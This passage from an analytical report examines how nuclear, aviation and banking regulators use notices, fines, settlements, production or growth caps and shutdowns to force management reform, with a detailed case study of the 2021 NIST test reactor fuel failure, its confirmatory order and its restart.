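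A missed committee meeting at a research reactor violates the technical specifications and therefore the licence. At most power reactors the committee rules are in the quality assurance programme, which 10 CFR 50.54(a) requires the licensee to carry out. The NRC could cite PG&E if the company's oversight committee never reviewed a reportable event, but would struggle to cite it for a poor review unless the members lacked the required qualifications or left out something they had to cover.

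Breaches of 10 CFR 50.7, the rule against retaliation, are nearly always acts of management. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024) requires a complainant to establish, before the agency will investigate, that they raised a safety issue that management knew about and then suffered or were threatened with harm, such as dismissal, at least partly because they raised it.

The last useful rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires that information a licensee gives the NRC, or must keep for it, be complete and accurate. It would cover falsified committee minutes if the licensee were legally required to keep them. In 2001 the NRC proposed a $55,000 penalty at the Palisades plant in Michigan because letters asking for enforcement leniency and an urgent licence change were incomplete or inaccurate.

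Except under the rule on retaliation, citations under these rules usually concern something specific, such as a valve, a meeting or a letter. Management's role is considered when the licensee has to explain the cause of the violation.

### Notices and fines

The lightest formal action is a notice of violation. To issue one, the NRC has to show that the licensee broke a requirement and that the breach was more than minor. The licensee normally replies in writing with the reason for the violation, the steps it has taken to correct it and the date when it will comply. An honest reply may name a management cause such as understaffing, but the licensee decides what to write and can often satisfy the NRC with a new procedure and some training.

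Issuing a notice of violation takes the NRC little effort, but it doesn't send one for most violations linked to Green findings. If the licensee has an adequate corrective action programme, the NRC normally records a "noncited violation" and leaves the licensee to correct it through that programme. This saves time, but it is a problem when the violation is itself a sign that the programme is failing.

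The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, two fewer than in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These are the more serious cases, and the total includes actions against individuals and companies without a licence.

The NRC normally responds to findings at power reactors by rating their significance by colour and applying the Action Matrix, so a serious finding alone does not lead to a fine. The draft policy text attached to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (Crowell, 2025) lists the exceptions: violations that had actual safety or security consequences, violations that may impair the NRC's oversight, wilful violations (whether deliberate or through careless disregard), and violations with no associated finding. The final policy took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026).

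Slow correction counts heavily once a case qualifies for a fine. The NRC starts from a base amount and normally considers whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the problem and whether it corrected the problem promptly and comprehensively.

| | Prompt, comprehensive correction | Slow or narrow correction |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for finding the problem | No fine | Base fine |
| No credit for finding it | Base fine | Twice the base fine |

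Under the draft, slow correction "will always result" in at least the base fine, but only in cases that already qualify for one. The two Browns Ferry violations were White findings, and both brought notices without a fine. In 2016, the NRC proposed to fine TVA $140,000 because staff there had skipped hourly fire patrols while fire protection equipment was out of service.

These are small sums for a power company. PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026) gives the maximum as $372,240 per violation per day. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour would take in $40,000 an hour, enough to cover the maximum daily fine in just over nine hours and TVA's fine in three and a half. The managers don't pay the fines themselves. TVA is a federal corporation funded by its electricity sales, so its customers ultimately pay. Fines probably hurt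 more than their size alone would imply, because they are public and directors ask about them, but they don't require anyone to run the plant differently.

### The settlement at Palisades

The NRC can negotiate commitments about management. Since 2004 it has offered mediation in enforcement cases, mostly after its investigators have finished. A mediator helps the NRC and the licensee agree terms, which the NRC then issues as a confirmatory order. The NRC's *Enforcement Alternative Dispute Resolution Program* explains that the licensee must consent in writing and give up its right to a hearing. A licensee that fails to carry out the terms can face further enforcement. The terms are normally public, although the talks are confidential.

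A confirmatory order rests on the licensee's consent, so the NRC doesn't have to prove a violation. The order can also include measures that no rule requires, such as the safety culture assessment at the NIST reactor.

The Palisades case began on May 18, 2011, when Entergy owned the plant. After heavy rain, water leaked through the ceiling of the control room, which sat below a 300,000-gallon tank of water for emergencies. The NRC's *In the Matter of Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc., Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2016) describes what followed. Staff reported the leak, but four employees who had written or received emails identifying the tank or its pipes as the almost certain source did not record this information in the corrective action programme. In June, Entergy found leaks in the space below the tank and failed to do the evaluations its own procedure required. Workers replaced most of the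 tank two years after the leak, according to Michigan Public's *In new settlement, regulators won't propose fine on Palisades nuclear plant* (2016).

NRC investigators opened a case in June 2012 and finished in March 2015. The agency concluded that the four had acted wilfully and sent Entergy a summary in February 2016. The two sides met on March 25, and the NRC issued the order on May 16, almost exactly five years after the leak.

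Entergy denied that anyone had acted wilfully and blamed "deficiencies in the organizational safety culture". The parties agreed to disagree. Entergy conceded little by blaming its safety culture, because having a poor one is not against the rules, whereas a wilful violation can bring a fine.

Under the order, Entergy had to write a case study of the leak, use it to train the plant's leaders and several departments, and present it to other companies. It also had to review two procedures and hold public meetings. A subcommittee of its Safety Review Committee had to report to the Chief Nuclear Officer by the end of 2017 on how effective the training was, and the NRC could inspect the report. In return, the NRC issued no notice of violation and proposed no fine. The NRC would count the order as an escalated action for only one year, which ended about six months before the subcommittee's report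 was due.

The terms of the Palisades order were weak on management. Entergy had already replaced some managers, commissioned an outside culture assessment and started a recovery plan, but the binding part of the order includes none of this. Under the NRC's 2024 manual, negotiators should write such earlier steps into an order if they want to be able to enforce them, and should be careful with undefined words such as "effective". The Palisades order requires revisions to procedures "as appropriate" and a report on effectiveness, but doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness.

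Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, called the order "years-late and meaningless" in *NRC lets Entergy get away with murder at Palisades*. It is fair to call the order late, but "meaningless" goes too far, because the order gave a safety committee a task with a deadline and gave inspectors the right to see the result.

The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists three mediated orders to Palisades in just over four years. The leak happened eight months before the first order, so the series doesn't prove that the orders don't work. The first order, in January 2012, dealt with an operator who had left the reactor controls without permission. Like the 2016 order, it called for a case study, but it also required a safety culture assessment of the operations department.

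A settlement requires a negotiating team and several years of follow-up from the agency, and it can fail if the follow-up is poor. NRC OIG's *Memorandum Report*, an audit from the programme's early years, recommended procedures for following up and closing confirmatory orders, and a single system to track the cases.

### Orders without consent

If a licensee won't agree, the NRC can impose an order. Its manual allows it to modify a licence when a change in equipment, procedures, personnel or "management controls" is necessary. An enforcement order makes a licensee comply with an existing requirement, while a safety order adds a requirement because the existing ones don't give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The NRC need not prove a violation to issue a safety order. Reasonable assurance is a technical judgement made case by case. In principle, the agency could order a licensee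 to put outsiders on its safety committee although no rule requires them. In 1996 it ordered Millstone's owner to bring in outside oversight.

This power is hard to use against a weak committee. If the licensee requests a hearing, the order normally has no effect until the hearing is over. The NRC can make the order effective at once if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. To do so, it needs a sworn statement from someone who can testify to the urgency, and it has only five days to answer a challenge. Committee minutes that show thin discussion would be weak support for such a statement.

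An imposed order can also fail after the NRC wins, because an order that creates a committee can't make its members argue. Many orders stay in force for the life of the licence, so the plant may have to keep a badly designed committee for decades.

UK inspectors can use a simpler tool, the improvement notice. An inspector can serve one if they believe an organisation is breaking a legal requirement, or has broken one and will probably do so again. The notice sets out the breach and a deadline for fixing it. The organisation can appeal to an employment tribunal, and the notice is suspended during the appeal. UK licence conditions cover management systems and organisational capability directly, so an inspector can serve a notice about management without first finding an equipment fault. There must still be a breach, and a committee that meets all twelve paragraphs of condition 13 but never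 objects to anything may not have committed one.

ONR can also give directions under powers in the licence. A direction requires the licensee to do, or stop doing, a particular thing, and it suits cases where ONR knows what it wants done. An improvement notice leaves more of the solution to the licensee, which is often better for a management problem.

### Action against individuals

The NRC can send a notice to an individual, suspend or revoke a reactor operator's licence, or bar someone from licensed work. It usually acts against people without their own licence only for deliberate misconduct, meaning they knew their actions would break a requirement. It rarely acts against licensed individuals for violations that weren't wilful.

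Penalties for individuals work against a supervisor who falsified a record, but much less well against a director who cut the maintenance budget each year, knew of no particular violation and never told anyone to hide one. The NRC does consider rank when it assesses a wilful violation, and the draft policy treats a senior official's order as a reason for leniency towards the junior official who obeyed it. But the NRC needs evidence of the order, such as an email or a witness. Investigations are slow and expensive, as Palisades showed. Punishing the people nearest the equipment may also lead their colleagues to report less.

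Bank regulators have penalised more senior managers. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, had agreed to a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's sales practices. He had left the job more than three years earlier, so the action could deter other chief executives but couldn't change how Wells Fargo was run.

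### Boeing and the limit on production

A regulator can also let a company keep operating but stop it from growing, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with Boeing. Managers who want to expand then have a commercial reason to address the regulator's concerns.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every design and aircraft itself, so it authorises employees of manufacturers to act on its behalf. At Boeing these employees, called unit members, can find that a part or an aircraft complies with FAA rules. Boeing pays them, and their findings can delay its deliveries. Their conflict of interest is similar to that of the line managers on a nuclear plant's committee, but their decisions have the same force as the regulator's own. By law the FAA can withdraw this authority at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate.

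After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress made it illegal to interfere with unit members and told the FAA to convene an expert panel on the delegation and on safety culture. The panel's 24 members reviewed seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and interviewed over 250 people. Their February 2024 report contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

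The panel found that Boeing had reorganised how its unit members were managed, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. Managers could still affect a unit member's pay and furlough ranking. On culture, the panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without reprisal, and many didn't understand the new safety procedures, which Boeing kept changing.

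The panel had done most of its work before January 5, 2024, when a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the plug during a repair at the factory and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place, and nobody had recorded the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and also criticised the FAA's surveillance.

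The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same model. On January 24 it let them return to service after inspection, but said it would not agree to any increase in 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. This held the rate to 38 aircraft a month. In February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan that took account of the expert panel's findings. Boeing accepted the production limit, so no court has ruled on the extent of the FAA's power to impose one.

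For more than a year the limit had little direct effect because Boeing was building fewer than 38 a month anyway, partly due to a strike in late 2024. It still mattered because Boeing's recovery depended on higher output. If a 737 MAX sells for about $50 million, four more a month would bring in about $2.4 billion a year. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve an aircraft the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

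Later that month the FAA let Boeing's unit members resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month. Boeing planned to increase production to 47 a month in 2026, again subject to the FAA's agreement. The FAA had renewed the delegation for three years in mid-2025.

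Boeing and the FAA tracked six measures of production, including rework, parts shortages and employee proficiency. These are sensible tests of whether a factory is ready to build faster, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a unit member can refuse to sign without losing pay. An increase in the production limit is therefore much weaker evidence about the independence that worried the expert panel than about Boeing's production.

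A production limit also takes a lot of work to oversee, because somebody has to judge the company's progress continuously. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. Airlines waiting for aircraft and suppliers with idle staff have reasons to want the limit lifted early.

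### Wells Fargo and the limit on growth

The Federal Reserve tied its limit on Wells Fargo much more closely to governance. The bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank first paid fines, including $185 million in 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, with the bank's consent, capped its total assets at their end-of-2017 level, about $1.95 trillion.

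US bank regulators have a legal advantage over the NRC. They can act against an "unsafe or unsound" practice, which can include weak board oversight, without showing that the bank broke a specific rule. One Federal Reserve order required a bank to write one plan to make its board more effective and another to improve risk management. The bank could not grow again until the Federal Reserve had approved both plans and the bank had adopted them, carried them out and paid for an outside review of the results. It also agreed to replace four directors that year.

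The cap lasted more than seven years, until June 2025. Over that time JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo's largest competitor, grew by about 70%. Wells Fargo replaced its chief executive and much of its senior management, and the Federal Reserve found that the bank had met the conditions for growth. The order's other requirements stayed in force when the cap ended.

The Wells Fargo cap is probably the best example of an enforcement action that changed governance, but the case doesn't show how much the cap contributed, because the bank was also under heavy pressure from courts, Congress and other regulators. The cap didn't produce quick reform. In December 2022 the bank agreed to pay $3.7 billion over widespread mistreatment of customers, some of which had continued under the cap. The Federal Reserve also had to adjust the cap in 2020 so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses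 in the pandemic.

The condition for release was better designed than Boeing's because it named the board and the risk function and required an outsider to check the work. A limit on growth would be hard to apply to a nuclear plant, which usually runs at full power and has no plans to grow. The equivalent for a reactor would be a power reduction, which costs money immediately and may not help fix a problem in the maintenance department.

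### Shutdown

The NRC orders a shutdown if it lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate the plant safely. It can also suspend a licence, though it ordinarily doesn't suspend an activity for a violation that wasn't wilful and that the licensee has adequately corrected. It may revoke a licence if, for example, the licensee is unable or unwilling to comply, or refuses to correct a violation.

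A shutdown gets the board's attention more surely than anything else, since the hypothetical reactor above loses $960,000 in sales every day it is shut down. It also lets the regulator make restart depend on changes in management, as the NRC did at Millstone and Davis-Besse. Both plants were already shut down when the NRC required its approval for restart, so it didn't have to justify stopping a running reactor.

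In the UK, licence condition 31 requires a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process if ONR directs it to. ONR's predecessor stopped work in the fuel processing area at Dounreay, in northern Scotland, after a digger cut a power cable in May 1998. The safety audit that followed made 143 recommendations, many of them about management, and found that the site's operator had come to depend too much on contractors. The incident justified so broad an audit mainly because it showed the regulators how weak the organisation had become.

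A shutdown is a drastic step that can affect electricity supplies and jobs, and a regulator that orders one wrongly will lose authority as well as the case. Managers know this, so the threat has little effect when the regulator's concern is a committee that asks too few questions.

### Fines or agreements

The NRC has good reasons to prefer a settlement when management is the problem. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) notes that the agency typically seeks broader corrective action in a settlement than it could get through ordinary enforcement, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) makes the same point in the current guidance. For example, in a 2009 order on alleged retaliation at Browns Ferry, TVA made two commitments that a fine could not have produced. It agreed to review proposed disciplinary actions before they took effect to make sure they wouldn't punish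 or discourage people who raised concerns, and to commission two more independent safety culture surveys by the end of 2013.

Speed is a limited reason to prefer mediation, because mediation doesn't shorten the investigation that comes before it. At Palisades, the order came twelve weeks after the NRC's letter to Entergy, which is quick compared with a contested hearing, but the investigation had already taken nearly three years.

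Hilton (2008), in *Post-Investigation Alternative Dispute Resolution*, slides from the NRC's enforcement office, argued that a settlement still deters because the licensee's commitments have a larger total impact on the company than ordinary corrective action. This is plausible, especially because the fines are so small. Suppose that postponing a repair saves $2 million and managers expect a one in ten chance of being fined. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make the delay unprofitable on average, which would take 54 daily penalties even at the statutory maximum. The fines at Browns Ferry and Palisades were far smaller.

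The loss of precedent is a more serious objection. A notice of violation states which rule the licensee broke and how seriously the NRC regards it, so other licensees can compare their own conduct with it. The Palisades order does not decide whether four people who kept an almost certain diagnosis out of the corrective action programme showed careless disregard or were following the habits of their workplace, although a decision on that question would have helped.

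How well an agreement works also depends on what happens when a company breaks it. In December 2015 Boeing paid the FAA $12 million to settle several cases and promised to improve its compliance and how it held managers accountable for it, with further penalties if it fell short. Both 737 MAX crashes happened while the agreement was in force. In 2021 the FAA found that Boeing had missed some of its targets and collected $5.4 million, a trivial sum for a company of that size.

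The NRC can sometimes get commitments from a licensee without dropping the violation. In 2006 it settled a case at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, where a contract engineer had deliberately ignored procedures. The licensee accepted that he had done so, received a notice of violation without a fine, and agreed to further corrective action in a confirmatory order. For a management problem, this kind of settlement seems better than a fine or the Palisades terms, but a licensee that expects to win a hearing on wilfulness probably won't agree to it.

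## The NIST research reactor, from accident to restart and after

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US federal agency for measurement science. Its 20-megawatt test reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland, supplies neutrons for experiments, and more than a thousand researchers use it in a typical year. On February 3, 2021, part of its fuel melted. The NRC inspected the reactor, traced the accident partly to management, and settled the case with a confirmatory order that required a culture assessment. It let the reactor restart before the assessors had reported.

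### How the fuel overheated

The reactor holds 30 fuel elements, upright boxes of uranium plates with coolant flowing up through them. A nozzle at the bottom of each element fits into a lower plate. At the top, a bar turns into a slot under an upper plate and latches the element down. The coolant is heavy water, which must not mix with air, so operators refuel the closed reactor by feel. Thomas Newton, deputy director of NIST's neutron centre, gave this description in the NRC's conference transcript *National Institute of Standards and Technology Test Reactor Event* (2022).

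On January 4, 2021, operators placed an element in a position called J-7, and video shows that it latched. They probably knocked the latch loose when they then lowered a tool onto the element to check its height. The evening shift could have caught this by checking whether the top of the element would turn, but did the check incorrectly. NIST postponed the startup for a month because of Covid, and started and stopped the coolant pumps about once a day in the meantime. Newton speculated that the flow pushed the loose element out of place. The element came to rest at an angle, with its nozzle on the lower plate, and coolant could no longer flow into it.

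Operators started the reactor at about 9 a.m. on February 3. At 10 megawatts the power readings began to fluctuate, probably because coolant was boiling in the displaced element. The operators had no clear threshold for shutting down and kept raising power. Fuel then melted, and radioactive gas reached the exhaust stack in less than a minute. The stack's radiation monitor shut down the reactor and sealed the building. The NRC reported that NIST calculated a public dose of at most 0.0008 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. Newton said ten staff went home after decontamination.

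NIST took four weeks to establish that the cladding, the metal skin around the fuel, had exceeded its safety limit of 450°C. Because the reactor had exceeded a safety limit, federal rules required it to stay shut until the NRC authorised a restart.

### The seven violations

The NRC's *Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022) covers a 13-month inspection that ended on March 16, 2022. Inspectors identified seven apparent violations, five of which NIST had already found and reported. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License of National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022) lists them.

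| Requirement | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Keep the cladding below its temperature limit | Inspectors saw once-molten material in and around the element's nozzle |
| Run the reactor only with every core position properly filled | The element in J-7 was unlatched and tilted |
| Have an adequate procedure for handling fuel | The procedure lacked information that operators needed to make sure elements had latched |
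| Have an adequate startup procedure | It told operators to watch for abnormal fluctuations but gave no guidance on how to do so |
| Have an adequate emergency procedure | It delayed the response unnecessarily, though not beyond the permitted time |
| Check every element after moving fuel | Operators did none of the three permitted checks adequately on this element |
| Get a licence amendment for any change that affects the technical specifications | NIST changed its refuelling tools without one, and the new dimensions made it impossible to verify a latch |

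The last of these violations began earliest, because the new tools had undermined the latch check before anyone moved the element. It also bears most directly on internal review, because the rule NIST broke, 10 CFR 50.59, is the one Diablo Canyon's committees apply when they review a proposed change. The order doesn't record whether NIST's own safety committee had reviewed the tools.

### From a loose latch to management

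In the first inquiry, which took a month, an internal technical group found fault with the training, the procedures, the operators' compliance with them, and management's oversight of refuelling. The old refuelling procedure had contained little more than an instruction to move an element from A to B, and new staff had learnt the details through a kind of apprenticeship.

The Safety Evaluation Committee, which reviews the reactor's operation, then set up its own inquiry with people from inside and outside the neutron centre. In August 2021 it added two root causes: NIST had no programme for managing change, and the operations group had a culture of complacency. It recommended 24 corrective actions, and NIST agreed to all of them. NIST sent the NRC a combined list of seven root causes that October, but the NRC's inspectors found weaknesses in the analysis and the proposed corrections.

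Later reviewers also identified problems with staffing and corrective action. The NRC linked the faulty latch check to operators' lack of practice, which NIST planned to remedy with a fifth shift for training and maintenance. In 2023, staff told outside assessors Quinn, Coyle and colleagues that managers had known eight people were about to retire and had hired nobody to replace them. The *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* (2023) also found that NIST had a written corrective action programme before the accident but had never put it into practice. One employee recalled that in 2018 anyone who raised a problem got the job of fixing it. Others mentioned latching problems in the 1980s and 1990s that nobody had recorded and shared.

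The best evidence against management dates from before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced it. In 2012, at NIST's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed operations and maintenance at the reactor and found weak procedures, no training programme, and problems with corrective action and the management of change. Quinn and colleagues found that NIST still hadn't dealt with most of these deficiencies in 2023.

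### The two committees

NIST also had a Safety Assessment Committee, which audited the reactor's operation and safety reviews. The assessors judged both this committee and the Safety Evaluation Committee ineffective. In their view, the Safety Evaluation Committee had missed the unhealthy culture and numerous problems that the root cause inquiries later found, and the Safety Assessment Committee's audits had missed the underlying issues. They wrote only a short paragraph about each committee because NIST had commissioned separate assessments of both.

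This judgement seems too harsh on the auditors, who had earlier warned about safety culture and operator training. NRC inspectors failed to follow up those warnings, and NIST later named complacency and training among the root causes of the accident. The auditors had apparently seen part of the problem but could not get anyone to act on it. Their reports needed to reach someone above the reactor's managers who would insist on an answer, and auditors with more expertise would not have fixed that.

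The Safety Evaluation Committee's record is harder to defend. Its August 2021 inquiry was frank, including in its criticism of operations, but it came after the fuel had melted, and the programmes it found to be missing had been absent for years. None of the seven root causes that NIST sent the NRC concerns the committee's own reviews, which is unsurprising when a committee investigates an accident that happened under its oversight.

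NIST then assigned a subcommittee of the same committee to track the corrective actions. The NRC evidently had doubts about this arrangement, because its order requires outside consultants to assess the committee's independence and how effective its oversight is.

### The order of August 1, 2022

The NRC and NIST reached a settlement after three mediation sessions. NIST agreed that all seven violations had occurred, whereas Entergy had refused to concede wilfulness at Palisades. Both parties also agreed that such violations normally belong in Severity Level I, the NRC's most serious category. The NRC would normally have proposed a penalty of up to $432,000, but it reduced this to zero and issued no notice of violation, citing the "robust nature" of NIST's corrective actions. A fine would mostly have moved money from one part of the federal government to another, so the NRC gave up little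 in return for NIST's commitments. The letter accompanying the NRC's *Confirmatory Order* (2022) warns that a wilful breach could bring criminal prosecution.

The table sets out the commitments in case EA-21-148, with deadlines counted from August 1, 2022, where the order gives them in months.

| Area | What NIST must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | The NIST director tells staff how the agency will improve safety culture, after the NRC has commented on the draft; the reactor's staff then discuss it at a compulsory meeting | November 1, 2022; meeting within two months of the statement |
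| Culture assessments | Hire an outside consultant; send the NRC the report and a written response; repeat the assessment twice | Hire by February 1, 2023; report within six months of the contract; each repeat within a year of the last assessment |
| Programme assessments | Hire consultants to assess problem resolution, root cause analysis, training, procedures and both safety committees | Hire by August 1, 2023 |
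| Corrective action | Start management observations and reviews of system changes; introduce a three-level corrective action programme | September 30, 2022; the levels by October 31, December 31 and March 31, 2023 |
| Employee concerns | Develop a formal programme that can take anonymous concerns | February 1, 2023 |
| Culture monitoring | Develop a formal programme to monitor safety culture | May 1, 2023 |
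| Training | Train all licensed operators to load fuel and check latches; add tasks such as fuel movement to every requalification test | Before restart; November 1, 2022 |
| Procedures | Write a procedure on how staff use and follow procedures; bring all operating procedures up to an industry standard | Before restart; February 1, 2025 |
| Benchmarking | Compare one programme a year with another facility's; send someone to two industry conferences a year | From August 2023; conferences until August 2025 |
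| Employee engagement | Reward staff for raising concerns, and recognise safety work in performance evaluations | February 1, 2023 |
| Leadership | Appraise managers on safety culture | Start of fiscal year 2023 |
| | Give the NRC a timeline for dealing with staff shortages | November 1, 2022 |
| | Present the causes of the accident at a public conference | August 1, 2023 |
| | Train senior leaders; send the NRC any changes to the Safety Evaluation Committee's charter | Within a year of the consultants' contract |
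| Equipment | Assess ways to rely less on people to make sure fuel has latched | November 1, 2022 |
| | Assess how the reactor's staff control changes to its configuration; design an automatic carbon dioxide shut-off for use after a major shutdown, or justify not fitting one | August 1, 2023 |
| | Install monitoring that gives early warning of mechanical faults during startup | Six months after regular full-power operation resumes |

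When NIST has done all this, it must write to the NRC explaining why it thinks it has met the order.

This order is much stronger than the Palisades one. It has dates, it covers the agency's director as well as the reactor's staff, and it requires outsiders to examine the safety committees. But NIST can meet most of the commitments by holding a meeting or sending a document, even if no one then works differently. It may also reject a consultant's recommendation if it gives reasons.

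The order gives the culture consultant a conflict of interest. The contract must require the consultant to help NIST carry out the recommendations, and the same consultant then returns twice to judge whether the changes worked. A consultant who criticised the changes in the second report would partly be criticising their own help.

### The culture assessment

NIST hired Advanced Technologies and Laboratories International, a contractor, on January 26, 2023. The contractor's team had five people with long careers in nuclear operations, engineering and quality assurance, and a psychologist advised them. They covered reactor operations and engineering, radiation protection and safety staff, but left out the scientists who use the neutrons. They:

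- ran a survey of 79 statements, which 55 of 57 staff completed;
- held 23 interviews and 14 focus groups, with the aim of speaking to everyone who had taken the survey;
- reviewed nine safety programmes and the records behind them;
- recorded 11 observations of people at work, including a reactor startup.

The survey average was 4.10 out of 5, higher than the team had seen at nuclear power plants with average performance. Many people, including some managers, had given every statement the top score. NIST's own survey in late 2021 averaged 4.13, and NIST had not checked the results with interviews or observation. If the NRC had relied on that survey, the culture would have looked healthy less than a year after the accident.

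In the 2023 survey, 89% of staff agreed that they understood the term "nuclear safety culture", but when asked to explain it, only two of 57 people gave an answer the assessors accepted. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assessors wanted people to connect the term with behaviour. An operator who can't define safety culture may still stop a startup when a reading looks odd.

The programme reviews are more convincing. The assessors rated six of the nine programmes "not effective", including corrective action, audit and employee concerns. They rated training, procedures, the conduct of operations and the culture as a whole "marginally effective". The grades aren't precise, since the report rates the management observation programme "not effective" in a table and "marginally effective" in the text, but many of the reasons for them are specific. The corrective action programme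 had too few staff, the employee concerns coordinator hadn't started work, and people had made handwritten changes to important procedures, including the one for reactor startup, without the review that 10 CFR 50.59 requires. NIST had broken the same rule when it changed the refuelling tools.

The assessors approved of the startup they watched, found staff open in interviews, and thought the three "marginally effective" programmes were improving. But they wrote that progress in introducing the new programmes and changing behaviour appeared to have stalled. Staff described "a strong push to get the reactor up and running".

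NIST's *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment and Response* (2023), submitted to the NRC, is dated July 26, the last day the order allowed. NIST said it intended to follow all 12 recommendations. It had acted immediately on one, which concerned a possibly "toxic" relationship between operators and the instrument and control staff, by bringing in human resources and the agency's ombuds office. It scheduled work on four others and planned to address the remaining seven over the long term.

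NIST had not started three of those seven: behavioural assessments of crew chiefs, a method for dealing with urgent problems, and a plan for programmes that cut across departments. Once NIST had filled the fifth shift, its members would need about another year of training and licensing. NIST expected to work on an interim analysis of causes until the second quarter of 2024, more than three years after the accident, and to develop its improvement plan during 2024.

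### The decision to restart first

The NRC authorised the restart on March 9, 2023, the day before the culture survey closed. The assessors still had most of their interviews to do and delivered their report 12 weeks later. The order's timetable had always allowed this, and the NRC had written in August 2022 that its restart decision would not be based on the order alone.

Before restarting the reactor, NIST had to explain what caused the accident and justify corrective actions that would prevent another. The NRC required NIST to finish the actions addressing the direct causes, such as the fuel handling procedure, before restart, and allowed others to continue afterwards under extra inspection. NRC inspectors checked that the environment for raising concerns was improving, and left further culture inspections until after the outside assessment.

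The NRC's technical case is strong. NIST stopped doing the height check that had probably loosened the element. A licence amendment now requires operators to test every latch by rotation and then inspect it visually. A second person repeats the rotation test, and nobody may touch the fuel with a tool after the camera inspection. The risk to the public was also small. The reactor's worst-case analysis, in which one element loses all coolant and melts completely, gives a dose of 6.4 millirem at the site boundary.

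All this makes a repeat of the same accident unlikely, but it gives less assurance about other mistakes, which could start with a different tool or procedure. The NRC had concluded that inadequate safety culture contributed significantly to the accident, and NIST had listed complacency as a root cause, so culture was part of what NIST had to correct before it could restart. Yet the top level of the corrective action programme wasn't due until three weeks after the authorisation, and the assessors found in April that the programme as a whole wasn't working.

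The NRC's *4th 2022 Quarter Supplemental Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022202*, which supported the restart decision, covers August 15 to December 31, 2022. Inspectors concluded that NIST had adequately carried out the actions required before restart. This doesn't flatly contradict the assessors, because the inspectors were checking an agreed list while the assessors asked whether the programmes worked. But the NRC could have had much better evidence on whether the programmes worked if it had waited.

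Waiting for the report would have lengthened the 764-day shutdown by 85 days, or about a ninth. The interviews finished on April 14, so the NRC could have asked for preliminary results within about five weeks. Researchers would have lost some time, though perhaps not much, because when the assessors visited in April, leftover fuel particles and leaks in the ventilation system were limiting the reactor to a few hundred kilowatts, a small fraction of full power. The NRC couldn't have known this in March, and NIST probably needed to start the reactor to learn how serious the problem was.

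A limited authorisation would have suited the evidence better. The NRC could have allowed testing at low power and withheld approval for full power until it had read the assessment and NIST's response. It kept control of the reactor through extra inspections and an enforceable order. But by approving full power, it gave up its strongest leverage over NIST's managers, who wanted the reactor running again, before it knew how much they still had to fix.

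### After the restart

The NRC's web page *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, last updated in June 2023, describes a gradual return to full power under continued extra inspection. TRTR's list of inspection reports includes a follow-up inspection at NIST that year. The NRC planned to keep issuing quarterly reports until it judged routine inspections to be enough.

Based on the date of the first assessment, the second was due by June 2024 and the third by June 2025. NIST also had until February 2025 to bring all its operating procedures up to standard. By late 2026, every one-off deadline counted from the date of the order had passed. The assessment and NIST's reply both date from mid-2023, so they can't show whether NIST met the later deadlines, what the repeat assessments found, or whether the NRC has closed the order. They also don't establish whether the Safety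 Evaluation Committee is now more independent. The consultants' separate review of the committee, any changes to its charter, and its minutes since the restart could provide evidence of that.

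## How regulators judge that management has improved

When a licensee replaces a cracked pipe, an inspector can examine the weld, watch a pressure test and close the case. It is much harder to check whether managers who used to postpone repairs have improved. Within three months they can take a course, rewrite the safety committee's charter and appoint a new head of corrective action, and an inspector can confirm all of this from documents. But the documents don't show what the managers will do the next time a repair threatens the schedule.

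Good behaviour during a shutdown is also weak evidence. A reactor that isn't running has no output to lose, and its managers need the regulator's approval to restart it, so they sacrifice little by putting safety first. How they behave after the restart is better evidence, but by then the regulator has already given up much of its leverage, as the NRC did at the NIST reactor.

### Evidence of changed decisions

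Regulators often start with the backlog of repairs. In 2003 the NRC became concerned that the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey were running with safety equipment that managers knew was broken. According to Lochbaum's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), the owner began monitoring overdue corrective actions and deadline extensions in 2004, and later counted the maintenance jobs that workers had to redo. Counting redone jobs is a useful check because a company can shrink its backlog by rushing repairs.

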